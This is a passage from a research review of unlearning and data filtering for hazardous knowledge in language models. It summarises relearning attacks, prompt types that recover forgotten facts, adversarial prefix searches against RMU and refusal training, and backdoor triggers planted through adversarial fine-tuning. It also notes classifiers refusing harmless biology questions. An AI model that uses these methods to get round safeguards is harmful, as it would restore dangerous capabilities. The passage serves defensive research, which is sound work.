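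A low score is weaker evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, because a model that practises half of a set of programming exercises will usually get better at the other half, whether or not it had learned to program before.

### Birthdays that stayed forgotten

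The birthdays also served as a fourth set of facts for the main test. In the first version of the experiment, the model recovered them after unlearning, as it had the other facts. After a reviewer asked about repeated names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran everything, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods, gradient difference and false teaching, but stayed high for RMU. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays beforehand, 35% is close to what the model that never learned them could achieve.

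This makes the main result more convincing in one respect. The test can indicate that knowledge was removed, so a finding of hidden knowledge was not guaranteed.

Because of the same reversal, Roger distrusts tests such as TOFU that are built on facts added by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning stores facts only shallowly, a method could remove all of those facts and still only suppress what the model learned in pretraining.

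Another possible explanation is that random facts might be easier to delete cleanly because they are unconnected and the model has to memorise each one in isolation. Roger finds this plausible but notes that the exact year of a historical event is fairly isolated too. If isolation made facts easier to delete, the historical dates should have been harder to revive than the WMDP and MMLU facts, but they weren't. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by mixing invented facts into the pretraining data of a small model and then unlearning them.

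So far, the evidence for this contrast comes from a single set of invented facts. The contrast also doesn't always hold, since the book title that Hu and colleagues recovered was also an invented fact added by fine-tuning. But a funder has good reason to give less weight to a new method that has succeeded only on such facts, and to ask for results on knowledge from pretraining.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

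Attacking a large language model that never had the knowledge is difficult, because retraining one from scratch is expensive and it's hard to say which documents taught it a given subject. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided both problems by using small image classifiers. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They chose 500 airplane images as the forget set and could easily train a comparison model on the rest.

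A classifier recognises an ordinary airplane whether or not it trained on that particular picture, so unlearning the picture makes no visible difference. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on unusual airplanes, which a model tends to get right only if it trained on them. The comparison model classified fewer than half of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods brought the original model's accuracy on these images down to about the same level, so by this measure they had worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set alone. The comparison model's accuracy on these images stayed the same, while that of several unlearned models rose to nearly 100%.

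Fine-tuning on the retained images taught the comparison model nothing about the unusual airplanes, so the unlearned models' improvement must have come from something that survived unlearning. The result also held with a forget set containing unusual images from all ten classes, with a larger network, and with a second image collection. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the retained images were replaced with new ones that the models had never trained on, so familiar images seem to be better at bringing back the forgotten ones.

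Forgetting 500 pictures is much simpler than forgetting virology. The closest equivalent in language models is O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, whose score on hazardous biology also stayed flat under harmless fine-tuning.

### Distance from the original weights

The methods weren't all equally easy to reverse, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which ones held up. The best predictor was how far unlearning had moved the weights,

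$$d = \left\lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \right\rVert_2,$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Circuit breaking had moved them very little, as had a method that gives the forgotten images random labels, and both were easy to undo. Methods that shrink the weights while fine-tuning on the retain set had moved them further and resisted better.

They also tried blending the two models. The weights

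$$\theta(m) = (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + m\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

run in a straight line from the original model at $m=0$ to the unlearned one at $m=1$. If the blends work well all along the line, unlearning has hardly left the neighbourhood of the original. Blends of the original and the comparison model worked badly in the middle, which suggests that the two had arrived at quite different solutions. The more resistant methods showed the same dip, and some of the vulnerable ones didn't.

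Siddiqui and colleagues designed three methods around these findings. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set to repair it. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning trains the model to make the halfway blend perform badly. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning far better than the older methods. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning produced the deepest dip but moved the weights less and was less effective. TAR added no resistance in these experiments.

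The methods most resistant to relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new images. UNDO, which Lee and colleagues tested on language models, has a similar trade-off when it adds noise to the weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes the idea further by repeatedly blending the current weights with random ones, so that after enough rounds the network resembles one that has never been trained.

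However, a large distance between the original and unlearned weights doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. Reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging their connections to match can move the weights very far without changing the model's answers or removing any knowledge. A small distance is a useful warning sign, but once developers start training for distance, a large one is weaker evidence of removal, and they still need to attack the model.

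### What the neurons show

Retraining tests give only indirect evidence of what a model's weights contain, because they measure its behaviour after retraining. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Shone worked on in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares individual neurons before and after unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, using publicly available unlearned models. A neuron here is a small unit that adds one fixed pattern to the model's activations, with a strength that depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

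A Chinese news report on the research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual test, which asks the model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning, compared with about a quarter if the ranking were random. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a similar test in biology, and those models did no better than chance, so tests of this kind do seem to detect ignorance of a subject.

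新智元 describes two ways in which unlearning methods hid a model's knowledge. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, built something like a switch. Text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that scrambles the model's internal calculations, while other text does not. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the model then suppressed it just before the output. These methods had amplified a group of neurons that respond to all text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times for TAR.

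The ranking test can also miss hidden knowledge, so a low score might be mistaken for partial removal. After unlearning with the K-FADE or CUT method, the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time. Cancelling a single direction in the activations raised this to between 72% and 84%.

In several models, the researchers reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. So few neurons could hardly have held many facts, although resetting them does copy part of the original model back in, perhaps including some of the missing facts. In 15 of the 18 cases tested in a companion study, the researchers had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a single fact.

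The companion study also suggests that a model that loses a fact may replace it with a plausible guess. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that a model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Deleting a whole subject cleanly may be hard, though, because unrelated facts share neurons. One neuron pushed the model towards the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

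### How much of the recovery is real

Even if the knowledge was there all along, a higher multiple-choice score doesn't mean an attacker gets useful answers. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project from a research sprint run by the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, examined this in six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One experiment involved fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. In the table, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO.

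| Method | WMDP biology, before → after mathematics | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on school mathematics closed 92% of the gap between it and the original model. School mathematics doesn't teach virology, so this result is hard to explain unless the weights still held the knowledge. Cancelling one direction in the same RMU model's activations closed only 57% of the gap. Similarly, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that some knowledge stays out of reach even after clearing away the junk that RMU adds. In this case, at least, RMU had not removed most of that remaining knowledge, because fine-tuning on a little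 mathematics recovered it.

Some of the other rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Gradient difference had severely damaged the model, and the model's MMLU score rose by about 30 points along with its biology score, so fine-tuning probably repaired the model in general. The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so it is doubtful that their higher scores reflect usable knowledge.

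The project also checked whether the models' written reasoning supported their answers. The main check covered questions where cancelling a direction had changed the model's answer. The reasoning supported only 40% of the RMU model's newly correct answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU model's. In the rest, the model contradicted itself or chose the right option without justifying it. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, but the judging was not blind.

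For comparison, among answers that had been correct throughout, only 63% for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU had sound reasoning, whereas the original model contradicted itself about 7% of the time. Much of the confusion therefore came from general damage from unlearning. The samples were small, so the gap between 40% for recovered answers and 63% for those correct throughout is only rough evidence that recovered answers are worse.

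A model can draw on a stored fact and then explain it badly, so a muddled explanation hardly matters when judging whether the knowledge was removed. It does matter a lot when judging the risk of misuse, as it did with the RMU model that Hu and colleagues could get to pick right answers but not to complete sentences.

Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology, so an unlearned model could rise from 25% to 46% by adopting that habit. The scores for IDK-AP and NPO-ILU after the mathematics training are below 46%, so they are weak evidence of recovered knowledge. NPO's 49.3% is only just above it, but RMU's 69.5% is too high for this habit to explain.

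The shortcut can't explain the recovery of Deeb and Roger's historical dates either, because every option in that test is a four-digit year and none is longer than the others. Researchers who want to measure recovery in biology could use the two stricter tests that O'Brien and colleagues built, and read a sample of what the model writes.

### Could a clean gap refill by itself?

One objection to judging removal by relearning is that a model might recover knowledge quickly even if it had been completely removed. Suppose a method deleted everything about Harry Potter from a model and left the rest untouched. The model would still know about boarding schools, wizards and British children's fiction, and this related knowledge might make the deleted material easy to relearn. A little fine-tuning on the novels could then restore it. The method would fail the test despite having worked perfectly,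 and developers might have to replace the deleted knowledge with invented material to pass.

Roger isn't convinced that this would make the test too strict. If the facts can be recovered from a gap so easily, a person bent on misuse might recover them too, and a misaligned model might notice the gap and infer what belonged there. For example, a crude method might replace every fact with its opposite, and anyone who spotted the pattern could then recover the facts by reversing the answers. Roger acknowledges that the answer depends on how the gap is made, and doesn't have a good sense of what a clean technique would look like.

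The reply works best for isolated facts. If a gap lets the model recover the fact that Cape Tolly opened in 1902 rather than 1903, the gap contains the date, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the date has not been removed. The reply works less well for connected subjects, because a model trained on half of a novel's plot can infer some of the rest even if it has never read the book.

For connected subjects, then, the fairest check is to train the unlearned model and one that never saw the subject on the same texts, and see whether the unlearned one learns faster. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model failed this check because it relearned Korean faster than a model that had never seen the language. Circuit breaking also failed when O'Brien and colleagues compared it with filtering. If a model without the knowledge could have learned it just as quickly, these differences would not have appeared.

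## Can prompts bring the knowledge back without any training?

Most people who use a language model can't fine-tune it or alter its activations. They can only prompt it or give it files and a search engine. If that is enough to bring unlearned knowledge back, unlearning fails against ordinary users as well as skilled attackers.

A prompt can restore knowledge in two ways. It can draw out knowledge that is still in the weights, for example by rephrasing a question, or it can supply knowledge the model lacks, as when a user pastes in a virology paper and asks about it. Drawing knowledge out works only if unlearning left it in the weights, so it reveals a weakness of unlearning but not of data filtering. Every method that tries to keep a model ignorant is vulnerable to a prompt that supplies the knowledge, because such a prompt works even if the model never learned the subject.

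When testing a model, it's easy to confuse knowledge it retained with knowledge the test supplied. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add so much new information that they may re-teach the model what it had lost.

### Questions about two invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested how much unlearned knowledge prompts can recover. They work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research presented their findings in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, on the TOFU biographies of 200 invented authors and then tried six unlearning methods. Four of these, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the model's weights. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, instead add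 material to the prompt to steer the model away from the authors it is meant to forget.

Their main measure of success was forget quality, a metric from *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark. It compares the pattern of probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers with that of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. When the task was to forget two authors, SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. SPUL and ICUL scored 0.266 and 0.405, and fell almost to zero with 20 authors, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four methods.

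A separate model wrote prompts of eight general types for each of 40 questions about the two authors, and revised the prompts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as successes. The table gives the success rates in percent. Without unlearning, the average success rate was 87.5%.

| Type of prompt | RMU | AltPO | SimNPO | NPO |
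|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight types | 84.3 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 72.8 |
| Imitation of system instructions | 87.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 87.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical framing | 82.5 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Text completion | 95.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| Direct question | 82.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Role-play | 87.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 82.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
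| Multiple choice | 70.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 47.5 |

Unlearning lowered the average success rate by only 3 to 15 points, and direct questions worked about as well as most of the elaborate prompts. SimNPO's near-perfect forget quality gave no protection. A score of 0.999 means that, over all the questions together, the model's probabilities look like those of a model that never saw the authors, not that 99.9% of the facts are gone.

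These success rates are hard to interpret, though, because Gupta and colleagues don't report how often a model that really knew nothing about the authors would count as leaking. It would surely happen sometimes. The judge gave 0.739 to a reply that got both parents' occupations wrong. One of the recovered facts is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the surname. Suppose that an ignorant model would count as leaking half the time. NPO's 72.8% would then mean that the attack closed

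$$\frac{72.8 - 50}{87.5 - 50} \approx 0.61$$

of the gap between ignorance and the original model. If an ignorant model would count as leaking 70% of the time, the same calculation gives only 0.16. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the verdict matched the judge's on seven.

Some of the recovered answers can't be lucky guesses. The AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as one author's award. The NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. So some of the knowledge survived unlearning, though the success rates probably overstate how much.

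Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 replies leaked, or 2.95%. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. However, they measured leaks differently here, by counting the words that a reply shared with a reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic would have scored close to zero. They also don't report how often the original model answered correctly in these languages, so it's unclear how much of the low leak rates was due to unlearning.

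A user may be able to recover forgotten knowledge by repeating the same question without rewording it. Researchers often test an unlearned model by having it always choose its most probable next token, but chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, so repeated questions get different answers. *Leak@k* measures how likely the forgotten knowledge is to appear in at least one of $k$ such answers, and reports leaks across unlearning methods on three benchmarks, including WMDP. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 100 answers reveals it is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a password that can be tried out but much harder for a step in a laboratory procedure.

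### Does this carry over to hazardous knowledge?

Gupta and colleagues studied one small model and short facts about two people, which the model had recently learned through fine-tuning. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, comes from pretraining, and misusing it requires explanations as well as isolated facts. Prompts have also done worse against some unlearning of hazardous biology. In Che and colleagues' tests, for example, prompts had almost no effect against the best-balanced unlearning method, while tampering reversed most of the unlearning. Prompts therefore seem less reliable than fine-tuning for recovering hazardous knowledge, but anyone with a chat window can try them.

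If prompts work by drawing out stored knowledge, they should achieve little against a model that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues tried two prompt attacks on their filtered models. One showed the model 16 questions with their answers before the real question, and the other searched automatically for text that would make it answer correctly. The filtered models held up well on the test that hides the answer options. On multiple-choice questions, the worked examples helped somewhat. Circuit breaking resisted them better than filtering did, though filtering did better on average against the automated search. The difference between the two kinds of test suggests the examples mostly taught the model how to handle multiple choice.

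### Supplying what the model lacks

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning therefore fails when the aim is to stop a model from doing something harmful.

They imagine a developer who doesn't want a model to reason about tigers. In their simplified world, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer removes every trace of tigers. The model still needs to know about cats, size and stripes for other purposes, so a user can tell it that a tiger is a big striped cat, and it can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

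$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}),$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material. With the right prompt, the unlearned model behaves like the original. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and they include knowledge that the model never learned in the first place. No unlearning method can do better than never training on the subject, so their objection applies to pretraining data filtering too.

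They conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They doubt that screening can catch everything, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. Teaching a model to refuse certain subjects also has a drawback, since a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

The paper contains no experiments, and its tiger example is convenient because one short sentence replaces everything the developer removed. To restore a model's knowledge of virology, an attacker would have to supply far more text and know which text to supply. The argument shows that removing knowledge from a model can't be a complete safeguard, but it doesn't show how much harder the removal makes an attack.

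O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test is limited evidence on whether prompts can restore the knowledge. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, but the questions were trivial for anyone who had it. Working out a plan from fifty papers that partly disagree is much harder, and the test doesn't cover it.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at this reading. A method that removed only the facts would leave the model able to read about them, so suppression has an advantage over removal here. RMU, which also scrambles the activations on hazardous text, might have the same effect. The advantage lasts only until someone fine-tunes the model, since no defence in the study survived fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

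A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, which can be useful to a closed-weight developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous documents in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. The model could then draw on those documents to help a vaccine laboratory, for example, without making them available to the general public.

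### Does tool use make filtering redundant?

Jerry Wei gave tool use as one reason for Anthropic's decision not to rely on filtering out material about chemical and biological weapons. He expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic also tried this kind of filtering and didn't find that it gave enough assurance against misuse. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise lists online retrieval among the limits on what training-time measures can guarantee.

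This suggests a stronger argument, that filtering is redundant:

1. Even after perfect filtering, a model with a search engine can look up hazardous knowledge and use it.
2. So the developer needs some way to stop the model from helping with what it finds, such as safety training or a classifier that checks the conversation.
3. Whatever stops the model from passing on knowledge it has looked up will also stop it from passing on knowledge it remembers.
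4. So a developer who has such a safeguard gains nothing from filtering.

The third step holds only if the safeguard is close to perfect. If users sometimes get past a classifier, it matters whether the model behind it has the answer stored in its weights or has to look it up. A monitor can also inspect the model's search queries and the documents it opens, whereas stored knowledge can go straight into the answer. Filtering could therefore make a closed model easier to monitor, although none of these studies measured the effect.

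OpenAI's experience supports the argument somewhat in biology and much less in cybersecurity. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, the company fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, browsing hardly helped. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Models have become far better at using tools since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

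OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. But this is weak evidence about thorough filtering, because half a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from.

### Replies in defence of filtering

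The best reply to the redundancy argument is that it fails for open-weight models, which have no dependable safeguard for filtering to duplicate. Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can trivially switch off filters outside the model, and fine-tuning removes most safeguards inside it. Filtering still isn't sufficient for these models, because the same user can connect them to a search engine.

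Another reply is that dangerous material may be hard to find. A pretraining dataset can include pages that have since disappeared, or facts scattered over thousands of documents that no single search would find. A model trained on the full dataset has already learned from this material, whereas a filtered model or its user would have to gather it again. This is plausible, but how much it matters depends on the subject. It matters little for the kind of biology in the open-book test, where one published abstract is enough.

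Defenders of filtering also point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss for some of it. Biologists wrote out procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, introduced errors, and asked what would go wrong. The model still fell short of human experts at this debugging, but it did well on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, some of which might require a person to track down the researchers behind a paper.

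Attackers may need tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, which is a good reason to doubt that a search engine alone makes a model dangerous. But this is a weak argument for funding filtering, because a filter can't remove knowledge that was never in the text. If a lack of tacit knowledge limits attackers, it limits them whether or not the model they use was filtered.

The last reply is that a person can often look up whatever a model can. O'Brien and colleagues made this point in 2025, but O'Brien has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he writes that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025. He can write code himself, yet he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A person with access to the same information as a model can't necessarily do the same work with it.

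### As models search and reason better

Better search reduces the value of keeping a model ignorant. In the open-book test, a researcher had to choose the right abstract and put it in the prompt, but a capable agent can find the papers, read them and notice what is missing. Better reasoning adds to the problem, because a model may be able to infer some of the missing facts from harmless knowledge even if nobody supplies anything. Better search doesn't make facts easier to extract from the weights, however, and a better unlearning method could still stop those leaks.

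Filtering's advantage over unlearning should therefore shrink as agents improve, at least for hazardous knowledge that is published and easy to find. It should last longer where the material is scattered or governments restrict access to it, so filtering and data controls probably work better together than either does alone. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. He thinks a robust open-weight model would have to be unable to reason about a dangerous subject even when given the text, and that achieving this needs new science rather than more of the known techniques.

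That is a reason to fund research on limiting what models can do with text in the prompt, and to fund monitoring of what closed models look up. It is too early to give up on filtering, because nobody knows how much the missing knowledge still slows a good agent down. None of these studies gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and compared how far each got with a practical task.

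## How the mode of release changes what unlearning is worth

Someone with a copy of a model's weights, including a thief, can attack it in ways that a chat user cannot. Training on ten biology texts was enough to undo most of RMU's unlearning, which nearly rules out the method for models that anyone can download. Outsiders who can only prompt the model cannot run that attack. The implications of a relearning result for research priorities therefore depend on how the developer will release the model.

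In the table, shallow unlearning means suppression that brief fine-tuning reverses, as with RMU and NPO. Robust unlearning means a method that would take attackers substantial effort to reverse, ideally because the weights no longer contain the knowledge. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a method in a large model, so the last column describes a method researchers hope to build.

| Release mode | What an attacker can do | Most relevant results | What shallow unlearning adds | What robust unlearning adds |
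|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, prompting only | Rephrase, retry, paste in text | Prompts recovered facts about invented authors, but barely moved the best-balanced method on hazardous biology | Possibly a useful layer behind refusals and classifiers | A better layer, since rewording a question can't restore a missing fact |
| Closed, with customer fine-tuning | Also train the model on chosen text, within the company's rules | Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU with ten texts, and Yoon and colleagues revived knowledge with filler | A layer that can vanish without anyone intending it | A layer that survives ordinary customer training |
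| Vetted access | Misuse an approved account or steal a login | None, if the vetted model keeps the knowledge on purpose | Little, except on subjects the user doesn't need | The same, but more dependable |
| Stolen weights | Fine-tune, alter activations, run without classifiers | All the relearning and tampering experiments | Almost nothing | A great deal, if the thief took the unlearned copy |
| Open weights | The same as a thief, but legally and for as long as copies exist | All the relearning and tampering experiments | Almost nothing against deliberate misuse | The most, because no outside safeguard remains |

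Unlearning is of little use when access is vetted, because users are vetted so that they can be given the knowledge it would remove. It could still remove knowledge of other subjects. Roland and colleagues appeal to least privilege, the security principle that people should have only the permissions their task requires. On that principle, a virologist doesn't need a model that can explain how to break into networks.

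Even perfect unlearning protects against model theft only if the company deletes the original model or guards it better than the unlearned one. A company that unlearns virology from its public model will often keep the original for vetted customers or its own staff, and a thief who gets into the servers would rather take the original.

### Behind a developer's safeguards

When users can only send prompts, even suppression may be worth having. Suppose that refusals and classifiers together let through 2% of hazardous requests, and that an unlearned model with no other protection gives a useful answer to 10% of them. If the two layers fail independently, the share of requests that gets past both is

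$$0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. An unlearning method that fails one time in ten has cut the successes by a factor of ten.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With the same failure rates and a correlation of one third, the probability that both layers fail is $0.002 + 0.014 = 0.016$, so 1.6% of requests succeed, compared with 2% without unlearning. Unlearning therefore stops only a fifth of the prompts that get past the first layer.

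The difference matters more when an attacker keeps trying. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87% without unlearning, 18% with independent layers and 80% with correlated ones. These figures assume that the attempts are independent of each other and that the company doesn't ban the account first.

The value of shallow unlearning in a closed model depends mostly on whether it fails on the same prompts as the other safeguards. Łucki and colleagues provide some evidence that it might. They searched automatically for text that, placed before a question, would get a protected model to answer it. This kind of attack raised WMDP biology scores for two unlearning methods, RMU (29.9% to 53.9%) and NPO (29.5% to 46.0%), and also for refusal training (27.9% to 49.0%).

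An earlier form of this search failed against RMU. Because RMU's noise starts only once the model has recognised the hazardous subject, Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to prevent that recognition. A classifier also has to recognise the subject, so an input that the model doesn't recognise as hazardous may well get past the classifier too.

This falls short of measuring $\rho$, because Łucki and colleagues attacked each model separately and didn't test whether one prompt could beat two layers at once. Their search also needed the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have, although someone could develop prompts on an open model and hope they transfer to the closed one.

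Removal should work better against jailbreaks, because disguising a question doesn't help if the model doesn't have the answer. A model that has really lost the knowledge would fail mainly when the developer missed some facts or the user supplied them. A classifier has a fair chance of catching users who supply the facts, since a pasted virology paper is easy to detect. This argument is based on how the methods work, and nobody has tested it. A company could do so fairly easily by collecting the jailbreaks that have beaten its safeguards and trying them on an unlearned copy of the same model.

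Classifiers already refuse harmless questions from biologists. Adding another safeguard that tends to fail on the same prompts would block more of these questions and add very little safety.

### When customers fine-tune the model

If a company lets customers fine-tune an unlearned model, even an honest customer could restore some hazardous knowledge without finding out. An insurer, for example, might do this by training the model on thousands of claims letters with much the same wording. Yoon and colleagues found that text with the right sentence form can revive forgotten answers even when the text is about other people. They also cite Deeb and Roger, who undid the unlearning of MMLU's business questions by training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

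Fine-tuning on harmless text doesn't always undo unlearning. Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but not the unlearning that Dang and colleagues tested. A method's results before fine-tuning also don't predict how well it will hold up. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the unlearning method SCRUB was the quickest to suppress the target authors' names, but text of the same form brought them back completely.

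Rules about who may fine-tune and for what purpose don't prevent accidents, because the insurer would pass every check on its identity and intentions. Screening the training data doesn't help much either. Microsoft rejects fine-tuning jobs whose data contains too much harmful content, but its sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence, and claims letters would contain none of these.

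A developer relying on unlearning therefore has to repeat its knowledge tests on the model after every fine-tuning job. Microsoft evaluates each tuned model for harmful responses before customers can deploy it. OpenAI also runs a check after training. A log posted on its developer forum, under the title *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, shows a step that evaluates the new model against OpenAI's usage policies. If such a test measures only whether the model still refuses, as the name refusals_v3 suggests, a model could pass even though fine-tuning had restored its hazardous knowledge.

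Deliberate attackers are harder to catch. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's data can look completely innocent and that the resulting model can behave well in tests, showing dangerous abilities only in response to a trigger the attacker knows. Classifiers that run while people use the model may still stop it, because the tuned model stays on the company's servers. This is the main reason customer fine-tuning is much less dangerous than open release. However, fine-tuning on Łucki and colleagues' ten texts weakened refusal training as well as unlearning, so a developer shouldn't count those as separate protections once customers can train the model.

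Li and colleagues point out that a developer can unlearn just before serving a model. The company could also repeat the unlearning after each customer trains the model, and shallow unlearning would then be enough to deal with accidental relearning. This would require an extra training run per customer and might undo some of what the customer had paid to teach the model, but for a subject like virology few customers would notice.

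How much this matters depends on how much fine-tuning companies allow, and access to fine-tuning for the strongest closed models is limited. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026. In July it cut off customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs. They can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027.

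Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

Google is more permissive. The examples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* use Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much newer model. Google Cloud advises customers to provide at least 100 to 500 training examples, and customers can choose whether to check the tuned model with its evaluation service. If a model like this depended on shallow unlearning, an ordinary fine-tuning job would use at least ten times as many texts as it took to undo most of RMU's effect. However, those texts were biology papers, and a customer's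 data usually wouldn't be.

Customers accidentally restoring unlearned knowledge when they fine-tune a model is therefore a small and shrinking problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. It could grow again if either company reopened its fine-tuning service, and it is still a problem for Google and for anyone who hosts open-weight models.

### After the weights are public

O'Brien and colleagues open their study with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* pointing out that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it. A company can fix a flaw in its classifiers for all users within days. If a developer finds a flaw in a published model and releases a better version, the old one stays in circulation, and attackers will choose it.

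The safeguard also has to withstand attacks that nobody had thought of at release. If $\tau(\theta; A)$ is again the number of updates that attack $A$ needs, and $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of attacks that people know at time $t$, the protection left at that time is

$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}_t} \tau(\theta; A).$$

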